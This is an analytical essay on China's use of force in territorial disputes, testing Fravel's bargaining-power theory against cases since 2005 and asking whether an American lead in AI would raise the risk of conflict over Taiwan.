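Mao's wish to rally people behind the Great Leap Forward is the best example of a domestic motive for force. Christensen made this argument about the 1958 crisis in an earlier book, and Fravel accepts it as an explanation for the timing of the shelling. But Fravel finds no other case in which China used a territorial dispute to mobilise the public for a campaign at home.

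Diversion is a more common prediction. In 2015 Robert Blackwill and Kurt Campbell, two American foreign-policy specialists, thought that Xi might escalate disputes with Japan or in the South China Sea to draw attention away from the economy. Fravel notes in his essay on Chinese diversionary war that people regularly make such predictions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Closing Window* (2025) combines the idea with the peaking-power argument, warning that Chinese leaders who feel short of time and options may gamble that a crisis, or even a war, will preserve the regime's legitimacy.

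The ambush on Zhenbao Island in 1969 is probably the strongest case for diversion, because Mao needed to unite the country after the worst of the Cultural Revolution. Fravel thinks unrest made the Soviet threat look worse to Chinese leaders and was not a separate reason to attack. These explanations are hard to tell apart when a government faces unrest and foreign pressure at the same time, because both predict force.

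The diversionary explanation and Fravel's make different predictions when there is unrest at home but a neighbour is willing to cooperate. A leader who wants a distraction can still provoke a quarrel, while Fravel expects concessions. China was in this situation on its Soviet border after Tiananmen and in Central Asia during the unrest in Xinjiang, and it compromised both times. A leader seeking to impress the public would also choose a well-known dispute. But in the most chaotic year of the Cultural Revolution, China fought at Nathu La, a remote mountain pass, while the better-known dispute over Taiwan stayed comparatively quiet.

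### What a larger set of disputes shows

Case studies of war leave out the many disputes that never became wars. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, criticised an earlier study of China for looking only at crises in which China used force. Such a study can't show which conditions lead to force, because the same conditions may have been present in crises when China didn't use it.

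*China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (Johnston 1998) uses a wider set of cases, drawn from the Correlates of War project. The project counts a militarised dispute when one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, forces, property or territory (Jones, Bremer and Singer 1996). It recorded more than 2,000 disputes worldwide between 1816 and 1992, so Johnston could compare China with other major powers.

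He measured how violent each dispute became in two ways. The first was a five-point hostility scale, from no military response to war. The second, for finer comparisons, multiplied that score by a number from 1 to 21 for the state's specific action. On this combined scale, threatening a blockade scores 4 (2 × 2), and using weapons of mass destruction in an all-out war scores 105 (21 × 5).

China was the second most dispute-prone major power, after the United States, until France took its place in the 1990s. China also tended to be more hostile than other states once in a dispute. Chance alone would produce hostility scores as far above average as China's only about 1 percent of the time, and scores as far above average as China's on the combined scale only 0.2 percent of the time. The United States got into more disputes but scored well below average on both measures.

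These figures don't show that China was unusually aggressive. Johnston warns that the number of disputes includes those that other countries started. China also had many unsettled borders, which created more opportunities for clashes.

Johnston then tested several explanations for the changes in China's behaviour over time. To test for diversion, he compared China's disputes with data on protest and unrest from the year before. The protest data stop in 1982, so the test does not cover Tiananmen, but Fravel cites this part of the study alongside his own case against diversion. Johnston also found a link with militarisation, measured as military spending's share of China's total power. It accounted for 24 percent of the variation in China's dispute behaviour, while he found no significant link of this kind for the United States.

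Johnston also examined status, which he measured by China's share of the major powers' combined power. If China gets into disputes because other countries deny it the standing it wants, it could get into fewer as its power grows. Johnston warned that this might not hold if China's expectations rose faster than its power. Beckley describes much the same danger when a long boom raises a country's ambitions and a slowdown then disappoints them.

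Johnston's study can't settle the argument between Fravel and his rivals. It measures China's national power and the share of its borders without a treaty, but not whether its position in each dispute was improving or worsening. Its unit of analysis is also much broader than Fravel's, because it counts threats that nobody carried out as disputes. But it adds a comparison with other countries. Fravel shows that China seldom used force relative to the number of disputes it had, while Johnston shows that when a confrontation did turn military, China went further than most countries.

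### Which explanations can be combined?

Several of these explanations concern different questions, so more than one can be true of the same war. A decline in bargaining power gives a government a reason to act. An opening makes the action less risky, and the wish to appear resolute helps explain why a limited attack might seem worthwhile. An article in Foreign Policy in February 2024 attributes wars partly to false optimism, with both sides thinking they can win. This is compatible with Fravel's theory, because leaders can expect their position to weaken over the next ten years and still expect to win the next battle, as Mao seems to have done in October 1962.

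The explanations conflict more clearly when only one of the proposed causes is present. If China keeps getting stronger and no rival challenges its claims, offensive realism predicts more force and Fravel's theory predicts less. If the economy stagnates while China's claims remain secure, the peaking-power argument predicts aggression and Fravel's theory does not. If China is growing and confident but Taiwan moves towards independence with American support, Fravel would expect a serious risk of force, while the peaking-power argument gives no particular reason to expect one.

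If China were stagnating and also losing ground over Taiwan, both theories would predict force. That would make this the most worrying case, but also the least useful for deciding between the theories, as 1962 was for deciding between Fravel and Christensen.

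## Has the pattern held since 2005?

Fravel ended his study of China's use of force by assessing the six territorial disputes that China had not resolved by the winter of 2007–08. He described the disputes with India and Bhutan, and those over the Paracel and Spratly Islands, as "effectively neutralized." He thought only the other two, over the Senkaku Islands and Taiwan, might cause a major conflict. Almost nineteen years have passed, which is long enough to check his assessment against what happened.

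His reasons followed from his theory. China had agreed with India and Bhutan in the 1990s on measures to keep their borders calm, and in 2005 it agreed with India on principles for a settlement. It held all of the Paracels, and Vietnam was too weak to take them back. In the Spratlys it held seven reefs, and its navy was outgrowing its rivals' navies. It had also committed in agreements with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) not to occupy more reefs or use force. A state in this position can expect to do well by waiting. But China controlled none of the Senkakus and no part of Taiwan, and the United States supported its opponent in both disputes.

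| Dispute | Fravel's outlook | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Border with India | Neutralised | A deadly clash in 2020 |
| Border with Bhutan | Neutralised | A standoff between Chinese and Indian troops in 2017 |
| Paracel Islands | Neutralised | Chinese ships rammed Vietnamese ones in 2014, but China already held the islands |
| Spratly Islands | Neutralised | No battle, but harassment at sea and large artificial islands |
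| Senkaku Islands | Dangerous | Crises in 2010 and 2012, then regular Chinese patrols |
| Taiwan | Most dangerous | Large military exercises since 2022 |

Fravel was right about Taiwan and wrong about India. The disputes at sea are harder to judge, because China has greatly improved its position in them without fighting a battle.

### Two crises in 2012

Japan controls the Senkakus, a group of small islands in the East China Sea, and until 2010 China did little to press its claim to them. Fravel (2016) argues in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* that China then changed its approach because it thought Japan was strengthening its hold. In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the islands. Japan had usually deported Chinese crews and activists within 48 hours, but this time it arrested the captain under Japanese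 law and held him for more than two weeks. China cancelled talks and visits, and its premier threatened "further measures" unless Japan released him.

In 2012 the nationalist governor of Tokyo, Shintaro Ishihara, campaigned to buy three of the islands from their private owner. He complained that the national government was doing too little to protect them, and the Chinese government ships that had begun to appear nearby after the 2010 incident made his case more persuasive. The national government bought the islands itself that September, against American advice, to prevent Ishihara from acquiring them. China responded by sending ships within twelve nautical miles of the islands. Chinese government ships had entered those waters four times before then, and they made 66 patrols there over the next year.

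Both crises fit Fravel's theory fairly well. In each, Japan had taken a new step over land that China claimed but did not hold. The second crisis also came at an anxious time for the Communist Party, which was about to choose new leaders and had suspended a Politburo member, Bo Xilai, that spring. But China's loss in 2012 was mostly perceived, because Japan already controlled the islands and, as Fravel notes, the purchase did not strengthen Japan's legal claim.

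Neither response meets Fravel's threshold for force. He argues that the patrols still strengthened China's claim, which gave it less reason to use force later. China sent fewer patrols from late 2013, and by 2016 it was routinely sending about three a month. Fear of the United States probably mattered at least as much as the stronger claim. Fravel lists deterrence, especially the American defence treaty with Japan, as the main reason why China had never used armed force over the islands.

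The other crisis took place at Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of the Philippines and outside the Spratlys. Ketian Zhang, a political scientist at George Mason University, studied it in her 2019 article *Cautious Bully*, using internal documents and interviews with Chinese officials. She recounts that a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at the shoal on 10 April 2012. Two Chinese maritime surveillance ships intervened and others followed, and within a month they were keeping Filipino fishermen out. China also blocked 1,500 containers of Philippine bananas from its ports, officially because of pests. The Chinese ships stayed after the Philippine ships eventually left.

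In the previous year the Philippines had removed three Chinese markers from reefs and banks in the Spratlys, announced plans to award drilling rights in waters China claimed, and planned to upgrade a runway on an island it held. These moves fit Fravel's account of what makes a rival feel it is losing. But Zhang judges that none of them was enough to shift the balance of power, and they took place in the Spratlys, not at the shoal. China also gained more than it had lost. It had settled earlier incidents through diplomacy and could have rescued its fishermen and gone home, but it ended up in control of the shoal.

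### New islands on old reefs

Starting in 2013, China built artificial islands on reefs it already held in the Spratlys and put military bases on them. The work peaked in 2015. China was not occupying new reefs, so it could claim to be keeping its narrow promise to ASEAN. The bases increased China's bargaining power in Fravel's sense, because they made it much easier for China to project power over the rest of the area.

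The theory describes what China gained but doesn't explain why it acted. Other claimants had become more active after 2007, so Chinese leaders may have felt some pressure. But by Fravel's own account China's position in the Spratlys had been getting stronger, and no rival was building anything comparable. Offensive realism, which predicts that a strong state will take what it can when the likely consequences are acceptable, fits the island-building better. It also better fits the case of Scarborough Shoal, where China held back from building after President Barack Obama warned against it. In *Chinese Coercion in the South China Sea*, a 2020 Belfer Center policy brief, Zhang writes that the warning was a large part of the reason.

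The 2014 confrontation in the Paracels also began with a Chinese initiative, the operation of an oil rig in disputed waters. When Vietnam objected, Chinese law-enforcement ships rammed Vietnamese vessels. Fravel was right that Vietnam could not threaten China's hold on the islands, but that did not prevent a confrontation in the surrounding waters.

### Why China sent its coast guard

Fravel studies when China uses force, while Zhang studies when it coerces other states and which tools it chooses. She defines coercion as threatening or harming another state to make it change its behaviour. The tools range from cancelled visits and trade sanctions, through "gray-zone" coercion, to military threats and force short of war. In gray-zone coercion, civilian agencies such as a coast guard use physical violence.

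She argues that China weighs one benefit against two costs. The benefit is a reputation for resolve, which matters more when China faces many challenges and the international press reports them. The first cost is economic and is high when China needs the other state's markets or supplies. The second is "geopolitical backlash", the risk that the other state will draw closer to its allies or bring in the United States. The need to show resolve and the economic cost determine whether China coerces, and the risk of backlash determines whether it uses its military. When the need to show resolve and the economic cost are both high, China coerces only over the most important issues, such as Taiwan.

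Zhang tested this theory on the South China Sea from 1990 to 2015.

| Period | Need to show resolve | Economic cost | Risk of backlash | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | High | Low | Low | Coerced, sometimes with its military |
| 2000–06 | Low | High | High | Did not coerce |
| From 2007 | High | Low | High | Coerced without its military |

In the early 1990s the United States closed its naval base at Subic Bay in the Philippines, and China concluded that it could use its navy more safely. After 2000 China wanted a free-trade area with ASEAN, and the other claimants challenged it less. By the time they became more active again, around 2007, China thought that ASEAN needed China's market more than China needed ASEAN's. But American forces had returned to the region after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so China relied on sanctions and civilian ships.

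Zhang (2023) concludes in *China's Gambit* that China has used military coercion less as it has grown stronger. Her dataset covers Taiwan and foreign leaders' meetings with the Dalai Lama as well as territorial disputes. In the book's introduction, she reports 67 cases of coercion between 1990 and 2020, nine of them military. In the 1990s, half the cases were military.

This is evidence against the idea that a stronger China will be more violent, but China's strength may be part of the explanation. Zhang points out that a state that can get its way with civilian ships has less reason to send its navy. In 1988 China could take reefs from its rivals only by sending warships. By 2012 it had enough large patrol ships to keep the Philippines out of a shoal.

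Her findings mostly support Fravel's account of what provokes China. She measures China's need to show resolve partly by counting how often other claimants seized reefs, built on them or explored for oil. Fravel would treat many of the same events as losses of bargaining power, so both theories predict restraint for 2000–06. However, her main test covers only China's reactions to other states, so it can't show how often China acts without provocation. She classes the island-building as "proactive" coercion, which she leaves outside her theory.

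Zhang improves on Fravel's account by explaining why China has so often stopped short of force, which his theory was not designed to do. She also presents better evidence that China cares about its reputation across several disputes. Her interviewees said that China had punished one claimant to warn the rest, and one former government analyst said that Beijing was also thinking about Japan during the Scarborough crisis. Reputation explains little about China's concessions in the early 1960s, but it seems to have mattered more since 2007. Fravel came to a similar view in 2016, when he wrote that China's maritime disputes had become interdependent.

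The test is still small, since it has only three periods and Zhang rates each factor only as high or low. Trade figures don't show that coercion would have been unusually costly between 2000 and 2006, so she bases that rating mainly on what Chinese officials and experts said about the free-trade talks.

### Doklam and Galwan

In *Explaining Chinese Military Coercion in Sino-Indian Border Disputes* (2023), Zhang finds that China has used military coercion more often on the Indian border since 2006, while avoiding it in the South China Sea over the same years. She attributes the difference to a lower risk of backlash on the Indian border. That may be right, but coast guards can apply pressure at sea, while most pressure on a border in the Himalayas has to come from soldiers.

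In 2017 China began to extend a road at Doklam, an area it controlled but Bhutan claimed. Indian troops crossed an international boundary to stop the work, even though India had no claim to the land. The standoff lasted more than 70 days and ended without fighting. War on the Rocks describes the outcome as a setback for Beijing, which "seems to have blinked".

China was strengthening its position at Doklam until India intervened. In Fravel's theory, this kind of setback makes force more likely, but China did not fight. The episode may still have hardened opinion in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) quotes a senior strategist at a state-affiliated institute who said that China would now face its differences with India directly instead of shelving them.

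Three years later, on 15 June 2020, hundreds of Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan Valley, farther west. Twenty Indians and an unknown number of Chinese died. The two countries had held border talks every year since 1981, and no soldier had died on the border since 1975, as Fravel (2026) notes in *China and the border dispute with India from 1962 to 2020*. The head of India's Northern Command later said the two armies had been "absolutely on the brink" of war, according to the Lowy Institute.

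This case meets Fravel's original threshold for force. Before the clash, China had moved about 5,000 soldiers up to the de facto border, and some had reportedly crossed what India regards as the line. *China's Sovereignty Obsession* (Fravel 2020, reprinted in Majalla) explains the move as a response to India's efforts to improve its position. In 2019 India completed a strategic road near the border, then started a feeder road into the Galwan Valley, which China saw as a back door into Aksai Chin. India had also turned Ladakh into a federal territory that nominally includes Aksai Chin. In 2008 Fravel had listed road-building and laws of this kind among the acts that make a rival feel it is losing.

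China still had the stronger position on the border, and India was only narrowing the gap. Fravel thinks Chinese leaders were especially sensitive because Xi Jinping had taken a harder line on sovereignty and because the pandemic had made them afraid of looking weak. He rejects the idea that they wanted to distract the public, because China's state media hardly covered the standoff.

Galwan therefore fits Fravel's theory better than any other incident on land since 2005, even though it is the clearest failure of his forecast. He could use the theory to identify which Indian actions could make the border dangerous again, but not to predict whether India would take them.

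The clash can be read in other ways. Gokhale (2022), a former Indian foreign secretary, dates the increase in Chinese transgressions to 2008–09, about a decade before India finished its new road. India was also building partly to match what China had built on its own side over twenty years. On this view, India was the one losing ground, and Galwan was one more step in a long Chinese advance. Sankaran (2023), in *State or soldier?*, argues that China's army uses its operational independence to keep challenging Indian troops, so some crises may not reflect a decision in Beijing. That could explain a single patrol, but it is less convincing for an advance by thousands of soldiers in three separate areas.

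### Gaining control without a battle

Fravel's threshold for force suited a period in which China took reefs with its navy, but it is harder to apply to recent cases such as Scarborough Shoal. His rules count a clash between patrol boats only if China seized disputed land. In 2012 China drove the Philippines away from the shoal with civilian ships and without a battle, so the case could be counted either way.

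If researchers keep the old threshold, China seems to have become more peaceful at sea during the years when it gained the most control there. If they lower it, they would also have to count similar incidents before 2005 to compare recent years with Fravel's sixteen cases. In one such incident, in April 1978, a flotilla of Chinese fishing boats, some of them armed, spent a week in the waters around the Senkakus during talks on a peace treaty with Japan.

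The distinction between civilian and military ships is also unclear. Fishing crews may belong to a maritime militia that takes orders from the state. During the 2014 confrontation with Vietnam, Chinese warships waited some distance behind the civilian ships that did the ramming. In 2018 China put its coast guard under the People's Armed Police, which answers to the Central Military Commission. Zhang still classes the coast guard as civilian because the army does not supply its crews.

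China has a practical reason to stay below the threshold. In 2012 American officials avoided saying whether their defence treaty with the Philippines covered Scarborough Shoal. Chinese scholars and policy analysts told Zhang that Beijing expected the United States to stay out as long as China kept its actions controlled and non-military. Beijing therefore deliberately tries not to cross a line close to the one political scientists use to define force. This makes the number of times China uses force a poor measure of how hard it is pressing its claims.

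A better measure for these disputes would track control directly, for example by recording who can fish at a shoal or how often each side's ships enter disputed waters. It would have shown China's position improving at Scarborough and around the Senkakus in 2012, and it would help test whether that position had been weakening beforehand.

### The exercises around Taiwan

China began its current series of large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, counts six rounds before December 2025, when China held a seventh, "Justice Mission 2025". The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that this exercise simulated a blockade by navy and coast guard ships, and that such drills became more frequent after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024.

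The number of ships has grown more than the number of aircraft. By the Jamestown Foundation's count, Taiwan detected 232 flights by Chinese military aircraft and 32 naval vessels during a three-day exercise in April 2023. In December 2025, also over three days, it detected 210 flights and 48 vessels.

The two parts of China's bargaining power have moved in opposite directions. Its armed forces are far more capable than they were in 1996, but its chances of peaceful unification look worse. Taiwanese identity has grown stronger, although Fravel mentioned in 2008 that support for independence might be falling, in which case the risk of force should fall too. In late November 2026, after more than four years of Chinese military exercises, Lai's party made large gains in local elections but failed to unseat opposition mayors and magistrates in key places (Ha 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, December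 1, 2026*).

The exercise in August 2022 fits Fravel's theory well. Beijing saw a political act by the United States as a threat to its claim and sent a military warning, as it had over President Lee's American visa in 1995. The December 2025 exercise came during a quarrel over American arms sales, according to The Aviationist (2025), and China's defence ministry called it a "serious warning" to separatists and outside powers. But Taiwan Security Monitor points out that the exercise also gave the navy and coast guard useful practice. When China holds two large exercises a year, it can nearly always point to a recent speech, visit or arms sale as the reason.

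Whether the exercises count as force is also uncertain. Live-fire drills that rehearse a blockade of the whole island resemble the missile tests of 1995–96, which Fravel included as a borderline case. Zhang treats China's response to Pelosi's visit as military coercion. The seven exercises would add seven cases to Fravel's original sixteen if counted separately, but only one if counted as a single campaign.

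The latest activity is even harder to count because sources differ on whether it was a single exercise. *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026) reports that China held a large, unannounced exercise in early November 2026. A senior Taiwanese security official told Lee and Blanchard that it involved more than 100 ships at one point and was larger than the December 2025 naval deployment. But *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) concludes that the October and November increase in activity probably came from several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise.

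Taiwanese officials thought China wanted to pressure Taiwan and other governments before major international meetings. That would still be a signal, but a vaguer one than the shelling of Jinmen or the missile tests of 1995–96, when Beijing made its complaint clear. If Yang is right, there may not have been a single decision to explain.

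## Would an American AI lead weaken China's bargaining power?

An American lead in AI would weaken China's bargaining power over Taiwan only if it changed which side could control the island. Fravel assesses bargaining power by the land each side holds, the force it can project over the rest of the disputed territory, and political acts that make one side's hold look permanent. Having the best AI model changes none of these by itself, so the effect on China's bargaining power depends on how the United States uses the model.

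### From a better model to a stronger position

An American AI lead would not change anyone's share of disputed land. Right after an American breakthrough, China would hold the same posts in the Himalayas and the same reefs in the Spratlys, and it would still not control Taiwan.

The local military balance could change, but only after a good deal of work. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It concludes that even then AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. In the Taiwan Strait, someone would have to turn the model into a military system, such as one for finding ships. The armed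 forces would then have to test it, buy it, train with it and station it within reach of the strait, while China adapted.

Fravel lists "the development of new capabilities for fighting over the area" among the military moves that make a rival feel it is losing. A weapon can therefore have this effect before it arrives, as the Matador missiles did before the 1958 crisis. But those missiles were going to Taiwan, and general progress in AI isn't tied to the strait until someone applies it there.

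Software also makes local and overall strength harder to separate. A destroyer in the Persian Gulf is no use off Taiwan, but a program that plans air defences can run in both places at once. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that code, unlike missiles, is easy to copy. An overall lead in AI could therefore become a local one faster than a lead in shipbuilding could, though using it would still require drones, missiles and crews on the spot.

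The political route might be quicker. If an AI lead made American leaders more confident, they might openly promise to defend Taiwan, or they might receive its president in Washington. China would be reacting to the promise or the visit, much as it did in 1954 and 1995, and the lead would matter only because it had made Washington willing to take the risk.

AI also makes Taiwan more valuable, whichever country is ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis in the strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's added value raises the stakes in the dispute, but it doesn't weaken China's position.

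An American AI lead would most directly affect China's overall position, which is the variable in Christensen's theory. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and wider political effects. Of these, only new military capabilities would directly affect the balance around Taiwan. Loss of control could leave the leading country worse off.

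In Fravel's theory, a state's overall decline can only magnify a loss of bargaining power in the dispute itself. An AI lead could have this effect by making an arms sale to Taiwan look to Beijing like the start of something much larger, but without the sale or a similar loss, there would be nothing to magnify.

### Three kinds of lead

| American lead | Fravel's theory | Christensen's theory |
|---|---|---|
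| Models some months ahead, with no military effect | No reason for force | Little reason, unless the gap is widening |
| AI-enabled defences that make a landing on Taiwan much harder | Force more likely, probably as a warning | Force more likely, if Beijing sees a wider loss |
| Credible forecast of decisive superiority within two years | No clear prediction | Serious risk of force |

Suppose Chinese models stay six months behind American ones, and neither country's armed forces gain much from them. China would then have no new development in the Taiwan Strait to respond to. A steady lag is also not obviously a decline in China's bargaining power, because China would still reach each level of capability six months after the United States.

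That reasoning fails if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, by whatever measure, a country six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the same lag leaves the country with 25 percent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also raises the possibility that a small lead compounds into a much larger one. Leaders who judge long-term trends, as Christensen says China's do, might worry about such a gap long before it had any military effect.

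Theft could keep the American lead small. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House collection that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have.

Chinese troops would find it harder to land on Taiwan if the United States and Taiwan deployed thousands of cheap AI-guided drones, along with a network that finds ships and directs the drones to them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, advises the American military to use AI in ways that favour mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", which leaves more decisions to junior commanders. This advice is general, but all four would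 help the defenders of an island.

Fravel's theory applies most clearly here because the weapons are for fighting over Taiwan, China can watch them arrive, and China's claim is already weak. China would probably respond with a warning, such as missile tests or a blockade exercise, since the new defences would make an invasion less attractive. The danger might be greatest after Taiwan orders the weapons but before it has enough of them. China had a similar reason to act quickly against India in October 1962.

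But China's own forces have improved greatly since 1996, so the new defences might only slow a shift in its favour, and the theory predicts force only if China's position gets worse on balance. Arms sales have not always been enough to provoke force, either. After the F-16 sale of 1992, China fired no missiles near Taiwan until 1995. Defences against a landing would not necessarily stop a blockade or a missile attack, so China would still have other ways to apply pressure.

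In the most extreme case, AI systems take over designing better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the next. Chinese leaders become convinced that this will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage" within two years. Patell and Guest use that term for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across every kind of power, and to keep it indefinitely.

Fravel's theory gives no clear answer, because nobody has yet sent a soldier or a weapon to the strait. In 1954, though, Mao reacted to an unsigned treaty because of what it would mean for Taiwan in the long run. A forecast of total American superiority similarly implies that China will never get Taiwan, but also that it will lose on everything else the two countries might disagree about, possibly including the survival of the Chinese government. Taiwan would then be a small part of what Beijing stood to lose, and Beijing's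 motive would be the general fear of decline that Christensen and Levy write about.

Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a great power may fear subjugation if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI that performs thousands of functions as well as people or much better. Great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars.

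Washington would find it hard to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest point out that American restraint today is little evidence of what the United States would do with far more power, and that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large now but trivial once the United States has that power. American leaders and their aims may also change. These are familiar parts of the commitment problem, but the expected shift in power makes them much worse.

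*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence carries a significant risk of great-power war unless rivals don't grasp what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win. The last exception could matter most for China, because Beijing would have a good reason to wait if it thought it could still catch up.

Such a forecast would also be hard to make credible. In 2025 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. No government went to war in response. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

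*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND paper on the same question found that much depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work among the assessments that give the lowest likelihood of preventive war.

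Beijing might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest think such doubts would make it easier to reassure Beijing. If Beijing gave each of these claims a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

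In the earlier example of preventive war, a one-in-eight chance of losing all hope of victory next year is just enough to make fighting worthwhile if the harm from fighting equals a tenth of a year's benefits from the territory, but not if it equals three-tenths. War between two nuclear powers would do incomparably more harm than that, though Beijing might also see the loss it feared as incomparably greater than the one in the example.

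### What Beijing could see

China could count Indian posts and occupied reefs, but AI, as Rendall and colleagues write, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Existing methods for assessing its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about the balance of power.

An AI lead is only partly visible. Kreps suggests that governments could monitor each other's AI development by tracking computing power and energy use. This would show how much a country was investing, but not what its best unreleased model could do or whether its armed forces could use it. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event.

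A recent discovery in cryptography shows how an advantage can be partly hidden. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, and they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported them to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but they are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret.

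A Chinese official who read the statement would learn that the weaknesses exist, but not which systems have them, how hard they are to exploit or how long American agencies have known about them. The government's messages were also hard to interpret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three American agencies said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was.

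Anthropic and OpenAI present this work as defensive, and their statement is not about Taiwan. But if American agencies could use such a weakness to read Chinese military messages, they might learn when and where a landing was coming, which would greatly shift the local balance. China would not know about the loss, so it would have no preventive reason to fight.

China might instead fight out of overconfidence. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it, so that both sides expected to win. This is Fearon's private information problem. The United States could not easily solve this problem by revealing what it knew, because China would then change its codes.

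Partial disclosure creates a different danger. Once Beijing knows about one secret advantage, it may suspect others, and Washington can't easily prove that they don't exist. The fact that private companies made the discovery may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. The companies' close consultation with the government could reinforce that view.

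Fravel's theory concerns the decline leaders perceive, so it also applies when they fear one that may not be happening. In 1962, Mao misjudged Nehru's plans for Tibet, but he also had real Indian posts to worry about. Little in the record suggests that China would use force over a suspicion alone.

### How fast and for how long

If Taiwan bought AI-enabled defences over ten years, China's bargaining power would probably decline too gradually for Powell's model to predict a war. Automated AI research could bring much faster change, but factories would still have to build the new weapons.

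Some analysts fear that AI could stop a country's nuclear weapons from deterring anyone, either by locating its missile submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, China could keep its nuclear deterrent even if it fell far behind in AI.

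A two-year warning also gives a government some reason to delay. It could spend the first year preparing or watching whether the forecast was coming true, and still attack before it lost its chance. But delaying works only if the government can tell when that chance is about to end. If AI progress is hidden, it may decide that waiting is too risky.

The United States can't give up what it has learned about building AI the way a country can withdraw from an outpost. It could keep AI-enabled weapons away from Taiwan, but China would still not know what American companies had in their data centres.

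On the other hand, if China falls behind in AI, it can catch up without a war. It can do its own research, copy published methods or steal unpublished ones, whereas a country that loses a reef can't replace it. Patell and Guest note that if Beijing expects an American advantage to be temporary, American promises of restraint only have to be believable until the gap closes.

The cryptographic weaknesses are an unusually clear example, because the remedy is to switch encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. American and British authorities aim to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). China can change its encryption too, but that won't protect messages already recorded. The NSA says America's adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and Beijing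 could reasonably suspect the United States of doing the same.

### Does the finding transfer?

The best argument for applying Fravel's finding to AI is that Beijing has been sensitive to small and distant losses over Taiwan. It reacted to treaty talks, a planned missile deployment and a visa. None of these had yet changed who would win a battle, but they threatened China's prospect of ever getting the island. An American AI lead could be a much larger threat to that prospect. It could also spread quickly from one military task to another, and Washington could not make a binding promise not to use it.

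The best argument against is that in the well-documented cases China was answering something specific that a rival had done on or near the disputed land, and force had some chance of making the rival stop. An AI company in California is not trying to hold Taiwan, and its work would not obviously stop if China shelled an island. (Whether an attack could slow American AI in some other way is a separate question.)

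The United States was also far ahead of China in most military technology for nearly all of the period Fravel studied, yet he records no Chinese use of force over Taiwan between 1958 and 1995. This evidence is limited because Washington was reducing its support for Taiwan during much of that time, and its technological lead was old and familiar. A sudden jump in American technology might frighten Beijing more. Still, the long peace suggests that the American lead was not enough to provoke China while the dispute was stable.

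The case for applying China's territorial record to an American AI lead is therefore weaker while the lead exists only in laboratories, and stronger once it produces weapons around Taiwan or bolder American support for the island. The two-year forecast is harder to judge from that record, because China has never faced a comparable situation in a territorial dispute. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are closer parallels, since their leaders feared for their country's whole future.

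## How does Beijing describe its position in AI?

In December 2026 the best public Chinese AI models are some months behind the best American ones, and the gap changes with each release. In July the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models in the meantime.

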